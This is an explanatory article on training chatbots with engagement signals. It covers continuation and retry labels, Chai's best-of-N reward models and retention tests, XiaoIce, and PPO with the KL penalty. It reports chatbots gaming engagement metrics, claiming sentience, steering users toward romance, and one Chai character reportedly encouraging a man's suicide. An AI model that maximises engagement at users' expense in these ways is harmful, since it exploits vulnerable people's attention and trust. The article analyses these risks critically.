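# Training a language model on user engagement: PPO, personalisation and the risk to users

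## What does it mean to train a chatbot on engagement?

Training a chatbot on engagement means using records of what its users do, such as whether they keep talking or come back the next day, to change how it replies. The companies that do this mostly run social chatbots, which people use more for companionship and entertainment than for tasks. The technique comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

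Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she had a bad day at work. The chatbot replies that this sounds exhausting and asks what happened. She responds with a long account of a quarrel with her manager, so the company stores the chatbot's reply with the label 1. If she had closed the app, the label would have been 0. Nobody asks her whether the conversation did her any good. Engineers collect millions of these labelled replies, train a second network to predict the label from the text, and then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher with that network. Some weeks later, when another person complains about work, the chatbot is slightly more likely to ask a question back.

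The *base model* is the language model before this training. Strictly, the term means a model trained only to predict text, which would continue "I had a bad day at" with "work", but engineers also use it for whatever model they started from. The *reward* is the number a reply earns, here the 1 in the log. The log covers only replies the model has already given, so training also needs a *reward model*, a second network that can score new ones. It might give 0.8 to the question about what happened and 0.3 to a bare "OK". An *engagement signal* is any recorded user action that the company takes as a sign of interest, such as the long account of the quarrel. *Retention* is the share of users still active a set number of days after they first used the product. If 1,000 people start on Monday and 400 of them open the app on Tuesday, day-1 retention is 40%. An *A/B test* randomly assigns users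 to different versions of a product and compares what the groups do. For instance, half might get the old model and half the one that asks more questions. *Personalisation* means making the model behave differently with different users based on what the company knows about each, such as asking the woman with the bad manager questions and telling her brother jokes.

That leaves the *policy*, the network that chooses the output. The phrase "policy network" has two uses. Often it means the language model itself, so training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, and any word it produces may change. In other designs, the language model's weights stay fixed and training changes only a small separate network that steers it. For instance, the small network might take the complaint about work as input and choose between "ask a question" and "offer comfort" before the language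 model writes the sentence.

Operators can also use engagement to shape a chatbot without changing its weights. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, used a reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies. The paper presents this as a step towards PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an algorithm that would have updated the chatbot's weights. *SAGE* (2026) describes a product whose operators test the current prompt against one to three new ones for about 48 hours, keep the prompt with the best next-day retention, then repeat the process.

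### What the signals record

Signals differ greatly in how common they are and how long they take to arrive. The figures below for Chai come from Irvine and colleagues. Those for Meta come from two papers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers the Meta AI chatbot, and *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

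| Signal | How often it occurs | How soon it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Continuation | On every reply: the user answers or does not | Minutes (Meta's characters: an answer within 10 minutes counts) |
| Reaction, such as a heart or thumbs-up | Rarely (Meta AI: hearts on about 0.1% of replies) | At once, or at the end of the chat |
| Regeneration | When a user asks for another version of a reply | Usually at once |
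| Star rating | On request (Chai: for 5% of replies) | At once |
| Return visit | Per user and per day, never per reply | From one day to thirty |

Continuation is the most plentiful of these signals and probably the hardest to interpret. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023), which tested several signals on public logs from Meta's BlenderBot, points out that a user's long reply may be a tirade against what the bot just said. Irvine and colleagues found that adding one second of lag made conversations 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter, so the label partly reflects server speed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation ran more than twice as long on average. This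 is a correlation, in logs from people who were often very heavy users, and perhaps people turn romantic when they are already deep in a long conversation. But if romantic text predicts continuation in the training data, a reward model will tend to score it highly, whether or not it causes people to continue.

Hearts and thumbs-up have the opposite bias, towards the end of a conversation. Han and colleagues found that people often use a heart to close a conversation warmly. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-up tended to go to the pleasantries at the end of a chat. They also found that users don't give a thumbs-up when the model asks a clarifying question and save it for the final, concrete answer, so a network trained on thumbs-up scores wordy answers higher than useful questions.

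A user who doesn't react to a reply may still have liked it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) models this as $Y = Y^* \times T$, where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked the reply, $T$ is 1 if she was inclined to act on her opinion, and the log shows only the product $Y$. A 1 is good evidence that she liked the reply, but a 0 could mean either that she disliked it or that she liked it and did nothing. The mix also varies by type of conversation, since people copy a factual answer they like but rarely copy small talk, however much they enjoyed it. Nie and colleagues had this problem in production, where the ratio of positive to negative labels differed so much between, for example, romantic role-play and image requests that a reward model could do well by recognising the kind of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply.

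Regeneration has a similar gap, because Chai's labels treat every reply that users didn't regenerate as satisfactory. Star ratings look more direct, but 84.3% of those on Chai were the maximum four stars, so most of the information is in the roughly 5% with one or two.

Companies care most about retention, but it is the least practical training signal. To measure day-30 retention, a company has to keep the same users on the same chatbot for thirty days, and the result does not show which of several hundred replies brought anyone back. Han and colleagues therefore looked for a faster signal that correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher (one more heart in ten replies) had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For the same difference in thumbs-up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs-down they were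 7% lower. These associations are modest, and a person who already likes the product will both give hearts and come back.

The measures can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024), a study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found that the users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions in total, while those with the most sessions had short ones. Nie and colleagues therefore report both the breadth and the depth of engagement. Breadth is the share of periods in the test week in which a user was active, averaged over all users in the group. Depth is the total amount of engagement, averaged only over users who engaged at all. The two are best read together, because a model could raise depth by driving its casual users away entirely, which would remove them from the average.

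### Why companies want them

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also involves building a reward model and then training the language model against it, but the data comes from paid annotators. They follow the developer's guidelines to mark the better of two replies. This gives a clear judgement on both replies, which a log of user behaviour seldom does.

Collecting rankings from contractors is also slow and expensive. By Irvine and colleagues' account, contractors have to rank tens of thousands of responses for each system, whereas Chai's logs yielded a dataset of 50 million partial conversations as a by-product of running the app. Search engines and recommender systems got similar value from clicks for years. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) observes that many chat products have little to click on. This makes replies, hearts and return visits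 more attractive as substitutes.

The more principled argument for training on engagement is that it draws on the opinions of users rather than those of a few annotators. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, put the usual number of annotators below 100 and cite one project in which five contractors supplied half the data. Han and colleagues argue that such people cannot represent the users of a mass product, who have different goals and values. There is also a commercial argument. Irvine and colleagues write that companies running chatbots will often try to maximise retention, so it makes sense for them to train on something close to it.

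Nie and colleagues had both kinds of data but kept annotators as the main source of reward. They considered the user signals too noisy, even after heavy filtering, and too easy for the model to exploit. Annotators' judgments are noisy too, seemingly because people differ on what is engaging. When three annotators judged how engaging the replies were in the same pairs, the resulting reward model agreed with a randomly chosen annotator only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the model matched them about 71% of the time.

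### XiaoIce and the reply that is easy to answer

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as an AI companion, and by July 2018 it had 660 million users. Its makers judged it by conversation-turns per session (CPS), the average number of turns in one sitting, according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). The first version averaged 5 turns. The fourth, in August 2016, reached 23, and the average stayed there while the number of users more than quadrupled. Conversations between people averaged 9 turns in the same team's user study.

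Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot can inflate CPS by repeatedly asking "I don't understand, what do you mean?" So they averaged it over one to six months, reasoning that few people would return to such a dull companion. The long window also helps useful skills, which shorten a conversation by finishing the task but may earn trust that brings people back later. Both arguments seem right, but a long average doesn't penalise tricks that keep people coming back.

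The climb from 5 to 23 came as the team improved a system of many separate parts by trial and error, adding voice, images and new skills along the way, so it shouldn't be read as the effect of reinforcement learning. The paper describes chat as a sequence of decisions with engagement as the reward, but the team used that description mainly as a design guide. A high count is also not always good. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018) lists turns per session as something to minimise for bots that answer questions or complete tasks, and to maximise only for social chat.

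Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, came closer to the modern loop, because their policy was the language model itself. Neural chatbots of the time answered almost anything with "I don't know", which kills a conversation. The team wrote down a set $S$ of eight such dull replies and rewarded an utterance $a$ for making them unlikely as the next turn:

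$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a)$$

Here $p(s \mid a)$ is the probability that an ordinary dialogue model would answer $a$ with the dull reply $s$, $N_S$ is the number of dull replies in the set, and $N_s$ is the length of $s$. The reward rises as the dull replies become less probable. Li and colleagues called this reward "ease of answering" and gave it a quarter of the total weight. They gave another quarter to adding something new at each turn and half to coherence.

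Li and colleagues then had two copies of the model talk to each other. The conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, compared with 3.40 for the model they started from. Some of that gain comes from the set-up, because the reward discouraged dull phrases and a simulated conversation ended as soon as one side produced one. Human judges found the trained model's single replies hardly better than before (40% wins, 36% losses) but easier to answer (52% to 23%), and they clearly preferred its five-turn conversations (72% to 12%). After training, the model also tended to end its replies with a question. No users took part in the training, and Li and colleagues wrote that rewards from people would be better than their hand-made ones.

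### Three aims that are easy to confuse

A company might want a chatbot that is more engaging on average, one that fits each user, or one that leaves each user better off. It can succeed at any one of these goals and fail at the others, though people often discuss them as a single project.

Suppose that for 70% of users, jokes keep the conversation going 80% of the time and questions 60%. For the other 30%, jokes work 40% of the time and questions 70%. A company that must choose one style for everybody will choose jokes, which average 68% against 63% for questions, and 30% of its users will get the style that is less likely to keep them talking. If it can tell the groups apart and give each the style that works better, the average rises to 77%.

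Chai's and Meta AI's reward models target the 68%. They score a reply using only the recent conversation, so the same text gets the same score whoever the user is. Kirk and colleagues reserve "personalised" for models that learn from an individual user's feedback, which is how a company would reach the 77%.

Neither percentage measures benefit to users. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the same close fit to a user can make a personalised model useful and create a risk of addiction and over-reliance. XiaoIce's makers had already met this problem. The longest text conversation in their logs lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. To protect users' health, they set a 30-minute timeout on each session, and XiaoIce can suggest going to bed if someone tries to start a long conversation at two in the morning. A continuation label would count both measures as failures because they cut conversations short.

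## How does continued conversation become a reward?

Chai's system assumes that people who enjoy a reply will write back. Irvine and colleagues gave the first detailed public account of a company building this assumption into a live product. Their reward model chose among replies from GPT-J, a freely available language model with 6 billion weights. They had first trained GPT-J further on novels, because versions trained on ordinary dialogue were bland. They did not run PPO or otherwise change the weights after that, so their results show what an engagement reward can do when it is used only to select replies.

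### What Chai measured

*Mean conversation length* (MCL) is the average number of messages that a user sends in one conversation:

$$\mathrm{MCL}(\mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{C \in \mathcal{D}} |C|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a set of conversations and $|C|$ is the number of exchanges in conversation $C$, where an exchange is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Three conversations of 2, 4 and 12 exchanges have an MCL of 6.

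A few very long conversations can make this average unstable. Chai logged 531,044 conversations on 25 October 2022. Half of them had ten messages or fewer (counting both sides), but 1.2% had more than 500 and 0.1% had more than 5,000. The number of conversations of length $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-1.8}$, and a true power law with that exponent has no finite mean, so a few very long conversations could shift a test's result in either direction. Irvine and colleagues therefore averaged only conversations of at most 100 messages.

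Because of this cap, a better reply that stretches a conversation from 90 messages to 150 lowers MCL, since the conversation drops out of the average. The cap also means that the MCL results below apply only to conversations of ordinary length. Chai's pricing affects the figures too, because users who didn't pay could send at most 70 messages a day, and the data has a visible spike at that length.

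*Retry rate* is the share of replies that users asked the chatbot to regenerate at least once. Chai Research, the company behind the app, reported on its blog that the rate was around 20% when the app was serving over 70 million replies a day. Users also edited about 3% of replies by hand, which the company takes as a sign that a user has retried several times and is very frustrated.

For *day-30 retention*, Chai counts the new users who send at least one message on the thirtieth day after joining. Each test takes a month and may expose thousands of people to a bad chatbot. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, told Latent Space that such tests were "insanely slow" and that the company had cut its feedback loop to about three hours. MCL is the quick substitute, so a lot depends on whether changes that raise MCL also raise retention.

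### The continuation label

Chai Research argues that no single measure captures what makes a reply engaging, so it looked for signs that a reply was bad. The most obvious sign is that the conversation ended. A reply gets a *continuation label* of 1 if at least $K$ user messages follow it, and 0 otherwise. The engineers choose $K$.

Suppose the woman with the bad manager has a conversation of six exchanges on her way home, and then puts her phone away because her bus has reached her stop. Her conversation produces these labels:

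| Reply | User messages after it | Label if K = 1 | Label if K = 2 | Label if K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $K = 1$, only the final reply is treated as having ended the conversation. A larger $K$ also includes the replies just before it, because the user may have started to lose interest a little earlier. Irvine and colleagues tried values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and found that 2 worked best, though Chai Research reported that the choice made very little difference.

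In this example, replies 5 and 6 both get a 0, though there was nothing wrong with either. Over millions of conversations, accidents like the bus should affect good and bad replies about equally, so they add noise but don't bias the reward. Other errors don't cancel out. Like XiaoIce's bedtime suggestion, a reply that settles her question or wishes her good night makes her more likely to leave, so training a network on the label discourages good endings.

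There was also some earlier evidence against the assumption behind the label. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), an academic paper that predates Chai's work, included a reward for eliciting longer conversations, as a sign of engagement. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, then checked 30 possible rewards against what users said they liked. They put a range of chatbots online, collected about 46,000 exchanges, and let people vote individual replies up or down. Conversation length was no higher for the replies that people voted up, so the team left it out of the rewards they trained on. Those chatbots were weak by later standards and people rarely voted, so the finding may not carry over to an app like Chai. But the study compared length directly with stated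 preference, which Irvine and colleagues did not do.

Chai's dataset also gives a lot of weight to the heaviest users. Every chatbot reply becomes one row of training data, so a long conversation contributes many more rows than a short one, and nearly every reply in a very long conversation gets a 1. On the October day described above, the longest 1.2% of conversations must have contained at least 1.6 million chatbot replies in total, while the shorter half of all conversations contained at most about 1.3 million.

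This matters more because very long conversations may differ from others in content as well as length. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest of the conversation was over 50% longer on average. As with romantic messages, a reward model could learn to favour such claims whether or not they cause people to stay.

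### Training the reward model

Irvine and colleagues trained their reward model to estimate the probability that a reply would get a 1:

$$R(r_i) = P(y_i = 1 \mid r_i, u_{1:i}, r_{1:i-1})$$

In this formula, $r_i$ is the reply being scored, $y_i$ is its label, $u_{1:i}$ are the user's messages so far, and $r_{1:i-1}$ are the chatbot's earlier replies. The network was GPT-2, an older language model whose smallest version has 124 million weights, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot whose replies it scored. The team replaced the part that predicts the next word with a classifier that outputs a single number. In its final form, the network took only the last 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the conversation as input.

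Training compares each prediction with the label in the log and adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log R + (1 - y)\log(1 - R)\,\right]$$

If the network scores a reply 0.8 and the user continues, the loss is 0.22. If the user leaves, the loss is 1.61, so a confident mistake is penalised much more than a confident correct prediction. The largest dataset in these experiments had 24 million rows. The model card for Chai Research's *gpt2 xl retry and continue 12m reward model*, the largest version the company released, describes training it with two passes through 12 million rows on four graphics processors, which is a small job for a language model.

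The problem that Nie and colleagues had at Meta arises here too, because the reward model can reduce this loss by recognising conversations that were going to continue anyway, such as an absorbing role-play. This doesn't help it choose between replies to the same message, because they share the same history. The model could therefore predict the labels quite well and still choose badly, which is a good reason to judge it by live tests, as Irvine and colleagues did, instead of by its accuracy on the logs.

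### Choosing the best of four replies

Chai used the reward model for *best-of-N* selection. The chatbot writes $N$ replies to the same message, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Chai's default was $N = 4$. For the complaint about work, the four replies and their scores might be "That sounds exhausting. What happened?" (0.81), "My boss is a vampire, so I win" (0.77), "Sorry to hear that" (0.62) and "OK" (0.30).

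Picking the best of $n$ sampled replies changes no weight in the chatbot, but the user is in effect talking to a different chatbot. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) describes this selection as sampling from a new policy. If no two replies tie, the best of four will on average rank above 80% of what the chatbot would have written, and the best of sixteen above 94%.

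Researchers often measure how far the new policy has moved with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The usual formula for best-of-N is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0.64 for four draws and 1.84 for sixteen. *Theoretical guarantees* shows that this can be quite wrong. Suppose a chatbot has only two possible replies to a message and writes each half of the time. With four draws, the user sees the better one unless all four draws are the worse one, so its probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16. The true divergence is then 0.46. However many more drafts the chatbot writes, the true figure can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69, because at that point the user always gets the better reply. The formula keeps growing without limit. For a chatbot whose drafts are all much alike, then, drawing more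 of them changes less than the formula suggests.

Best-of-N is safer than changing the weights in one respect: every reply the user sees is one the original chatbot would have written. When Jaques and colleagues trained a chatbot's weights with a standard reinforcement learning method and rewarded it for asking questions, it began to write almost nothing but questions, including "where did you say to me?" Picking the best of four drafts from a fluent chatbot is unlikely to produce this outcome.

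Selection still favours any reply that the reward model overrates, and generating more drafts makes it more likely that one of them is overrated. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) examines a softer rule, which makes high-scoring replies more likely without always choosing the top one. Under some conditions, the softer rule does better once selecting on a flawed score has begun to backfire.

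Conversations on Chai were 6.9% longer with eight drafts than with four, and 13.6% longer with sixteen than with four, so each doubling added about the same amount. Each doubling also doubles the cost of running the chatbot and can slow it down. Chai Research could not test 32 drafts because users would have had to wait too long.

Two seconds of lag shortened conversations by 6%, so sixteen drafts would lose nearly half of their gain if they took two seconds longer to generate than four. Lag also distorts the training data. The reward model receives only text, so when a slow server or a poor phone connection causes a 0 in the log, the model learns to associate that 0 with the words of the reply.

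Best-of-N has to generate and score several replies for every message. Chai Research planned to use reinforcement learning next, so that the chatbot would write an equally good reply on the first attempt. Nie and colleagues at Meta later took an intermediate approach, in which a model that predicted whether the conversation would continue helped to select replies for further training.

### What the short tests found

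For the quick A/B tests, Irvine and colleagues randomly assigned new and existing users to either the plain chatbot or the same chatbot with a reward model selecting its replies. They tracked conversation length for at least twelve hours. With 12 million rows of training data, the reward model trained on continuation labels lengthened conversations by 50.9%, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The one trained on retry labels, where every reply the user did not regenerate counts as a 1, lengthened them by 20.6%.

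The continuation label's large lead is unsurprising, because it rewards almost exactly what the test measured. The retry result is perhaps more interesting, because a retry label contains no information about how long anyone stayed, yet avoiding the replies that people reject made conversations a fifth longer.

The amount of training data mattered more than the size of the reward model. Each tenfold increase in rows added about 11 percentage points to the gain in mean conversation length, while a tenfold increase in the model's weights added only 5. At 24 million rows the gain reached roughly 50% and had not levelled off. Around 14 of those points came from other changes, mainly letting the reward model read the last 256 tokens instead of the last three exchanges. Rows are also the easiest thing to add for a company whose users generate millions of labels a day.

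Star ratings were much less useful. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars out of four raised MCL by 8.7%, and one that predicted at least three stars raised it by 9.8%. The one that predicted four stars raised it by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than finding the best ones. This fits the success of the retry label, which also marks bad replies.

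They also tested the reward model on a chatbot that hadn't produced its training data. This was Pygmalion, another version of GPT-J that outsiders had trained for conversation. Without a reward model, Pygmalion's conversations were 16% longer than those of Chai's own version. Adding the reward model made conversations 37% longer for Chai's version, and Pygmalion with the reward model had conversations 54% longer than Chai's version without it. The combined gain was about the sum of the separate gains, so the reward model had apparently learned something about replies in general, or at least about replies from GPT-J.

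These percentages vary between tests by more than their margins of error. The same small reward model, on the same chatbot, produced a gain of 28.0% (±1.3 points) in one test and 36.9% (±2.9 points) in another. Irvine and colleagues warn that Chai's users and app changed between tests, so they report only improvements over a baseline running at the same time. Evidently this does not remove all the variation, so comparisons within a single test deserve much more trust than comparisons between tests.

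### Longer conversations and returning users

The study's most informative experiment ran for thirty days and compared three reward models with no reward model. Each group consisted of new users, who stayed on the same system throughout. The first reward model predicted whether the conversation would continue, the second whether the user would accept the reply without a retry, and the third whether both would happen.

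| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

All of these are relative changes. If 100 out of every 1,000 new users were still around on day 30 without a reward model, the combined label would have raised that to about 130. (The 100 is only an illustration, since Irvine and colleagues do not publish the underlying rate.)

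The label that produced the longest conversations gave the smallest gain in retention. The no-retry label hardly lengthened conversations but raised retention about twice as much. The 12.6-point difference between these gains is around twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger. The difference between the no-retry label and the combined label is too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show that adding continuation helped.

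Conversation length can be a misleading stand-in for retention. Chai's team usually gave a reward model a thirty-day test only if it beat the previous best on mean conversation length (MCL). The no-retry model's 3.6% gain in MCL would have been too small to pass that first stage, and Chai would have discarded a model that retained users better than the one it preferred.

It is unclear why the no-retry label did so well. The retry rate fell slightly more with the continuation label (8.7%) than with the no-retry label (7.9%), so sparing people the annoyance of rejecting bad replies is probably not the explanation. The two labels may have removed different kinds of bad reply. Pressing retry is a deliberate judgement on one reply, whereas people stop talking for many reasons. A reply that breaks character or forgets a name might not end a conversation, because the user can regenerate it and carry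 on, but it could still make them less inclined to open the app the next day. Irvine and colleagues do not report how the chosen replies differed from the rejected ones, so readers cannot check this from the paper.

The gains in retention also grew over the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so they increased about as much between day 1 and day 5 or 6 as they did from then until day 30. This pattern fits a power law better than exponential decay, meaning that many people leave in the first days and those who remain leave more and more slowly. Irvine and colleagues take it as a sign that the share of remaining users decays exponentially and that a reward model slows the decay. But if both groups shrank exponentially at slightly different rates, the relative improvement would grow at least in proportion to the number of days. If retention does follow a power law, much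 of the benefit comes from the first week.

### Reliability and what the study left out

Chai Research employed most of the people who wrote the paper and had an obvious interest in showing that its method worked. The company released its reward models and training data, so outsiders can examine those. But the case for the method depends on A/B tests, which outsiders cannot rerun without the app and its users.

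The published text is also unfinished. It gives the benefit of $K = 2$ as "X%", has an "X" in place of the margin of error for sixteen drafts, and still contains a note from one author to another about adding a discussion. The printed formula for the continuation label assigns one reply in every conversation both a 1 and a 0. The abstract reports an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, but the largest figure in any of the tables is 50.9%. These errors don't overturn the main findings, but they suggest that nobody checked the numbers very carefully before publication.

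Irvine and colleagues describe their goal as entertaining the user, and treat longer conversations and return visits as evidence that they achieved it. They did not measure user welfare, such as whether people in the thirty-day test felt less lonely, slept worse, or wished they had spent the time differently. Chai Research acknowledges in its model card that the company trained the reward model only on user actions and did not optimise it for truthfulness, helpfulness or the avoidance of harm. The company also advises against letting it interact with people unsupervised.

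Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023) reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of confiding in a Chai character called Eliza. According to his widow and the chat logs she provided, the character had told him it loved him and encouraged him to kill himself. Thomas Rialan, a co-founder of Chai and one of the paper's authors, told Vice that it would be wrong to blame the makers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work. The company then added a message directing users who mention suicide to help, though Vice could still get the app to describe methods.

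The report doesn't establish whether a reward model had selected any of the replies he received, and one death is not enough to show how the training affected users in general. But the study's measures could not have flagged his case, because a user who confides in a chatbot for six weeks adds to conversation length and, if he writes on day 30, to retention.

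## How does PPO turn the reward into a different model?

Unlike best-of-N, PPO changes the chatbot's weights until the reward model tends to score its first draft highly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, where an action is a movement or a button press. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token, and a reply is a sequence of perhaps fifty actions.

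### One training step

In the first step of training, sampling, engineers take logged conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the current model write the next reply. For example, it might answer the complaint about the bad day at work with "That sounds exhausting. What happened?" The reward model then processes the conversation and gives the finished reply a single score, such as 0.75.

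If this score were the only reward, the model could drift into any text that the reward model happened to overrate. Training therefore charges it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. This charge is the *KL penalty*, and it applies to each token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} R & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

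Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the reply, $s_t$ is everything before it (the conversation and the tokens written so far), and $T$ is the number of tokens in the reply. $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the probability the current model gave the token when it wrote the reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability the reference model gives it. $R$ is the reward model's score, which is given only at the last token, and $\beta$ (beta) controls how large the penalty is for drifting from the reference model.

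If the current model gives "What" a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the logarithm of the ratio is 0.41, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that token is 0.04. A token that is less likely under the current model than under the reference model increases the reward slightly. But the total penalty per reply, averaged over the current model's own replies, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

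The score of 0.75 belongs to the whole reply, and training has to work out which tokens deserve the credit. PPO uses a second network for this, the *value network* $V$, which estimates from any point in a reply how much reward is still to come. A token's *advantage* is how much better things went after it than the value network expected. PPO usually computes it by generalised advantage estimation:

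$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots + (\gamma\lambda)^{T-t}\delta_T$$

The first line gives the surprise at one token, which is the reward for that token plus the new estimate of later reward, minus the old estimate. No reward follows the last token, so $V$ is zero there. The second line adds up the surprises from that token onwards. Both $\gamma$ (gamma) and $\lambda$ (lambda) lie between 0 and 1. Gamma discounts later rewards, and lambda sets how much later surprises count towards an earlier token.

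Suppose $\gamma = 1$, and ignore the KL penalty. The value network's estimate is 0.62 before the question and rises to 0.72 after "What". The finished reply scores 0.75. The surprises are 0.10 for "What" and 0.03 for "happened?" (counted here as one token). With $\lambda = 0$, the advantage of "What" is 0.10, which relies entirely on the value network being right. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.13, the final score minus the starting estimate. This doesn't depend on the network's later estimates, but it is noisier because it includes the randomness of everything written afterwards. Engineers usually choose a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

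Finally, PPO adjusts the model's weights to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, making several passes over the same batch of replies. It also trains the value network to reduce the squared error of its estimates, and may add a small bonus for keeping the model's choices varied. The updated model then writes new replies and the cycle repeats.

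### What the clip does

Making several passes over one batch saves work, but after the first pass the replies come from a model that no longer quite exists. PPO therefore limits how much it can gain from a single batch. The limit uses the ratio between a token's new and old probability:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t(\theta)\hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t(\theta), 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\hat{A}_t\right)\right]$$

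Training maximises $L$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights during the update, $\pi_\theta$ for the model with those weights, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ for the average over all tokens in the batch. The clip function leaves the ratio unchanged if it lies between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer limit.

Suppose the old model added a closing question with probability 0.10, the question has an advantage of 1.5, and the clip range $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Training software commonly rescales advantages across a batch, so values of this size are normal. If the update raises the probability to 0.13, the ratio is 1.3. The question would then contribute $1.3 \times 1.5 = 1.95$ to the objective, but the clip limits this to $1.2 \times 1.5 = 1.8$. The contribution is 1.8 at any probability of 0.12 or higher, so the objective gives no incentive to raise the probability above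 0.12.

If the advantage were −1.5, the incentive to make the question rarer would stop at a probability of 0.08. But if an update accidentally raised the probability to 0.13, the objective would use the lower value, the unclipped −1.95 rather than the clipped −1.8, so the penalty would keep growing if the question became even more likely.

Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. With no limit on the updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than random. With a clip range of 0.2 it was 0.82, and the best version that penalised KL divergence from the previous policy scored 0.74. The networks were tiny and controlled simulated robots, so the results are better evidence that some limit is necessary than that clipping is the best limit for a chatbot.

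*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the clip only approximates a limit on how far the policy may move, by removing the incentive to leave the range. Updates to other tokens can still push the probability of the closing question past 0.12. The limit also resets with every batch, so if the probability rises by 20% each time, it will go from 0.10 to over 0.50 in nine batches. The clip therefore mainly controls how fast the model changes, and the KL penalty has to control how far it ends up from where it started.

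### How far the KL penalty lets the model go

Training as a whole tries to maximise the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that achieves this has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\left(R(x,y)/\beta\right)}{Z(x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the conversation, $y$ is a reply, and $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* used a token-by-token version of the formula for chatbots.

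Suppose that the reference model has two possible replies to the complaint about work. It gives a plain reply with probability 0.8, after which users continue 60% of the time. It gives a reply ending in a question with probability 0.2, after which they continue 75% of the time. If the reward is the chance of continuing, the best policy depends on $\beta$ as follows:

| β | Share of replies ending in a question | Chance that the user continues |
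|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 0.02 | 0.998 | 0.75 |

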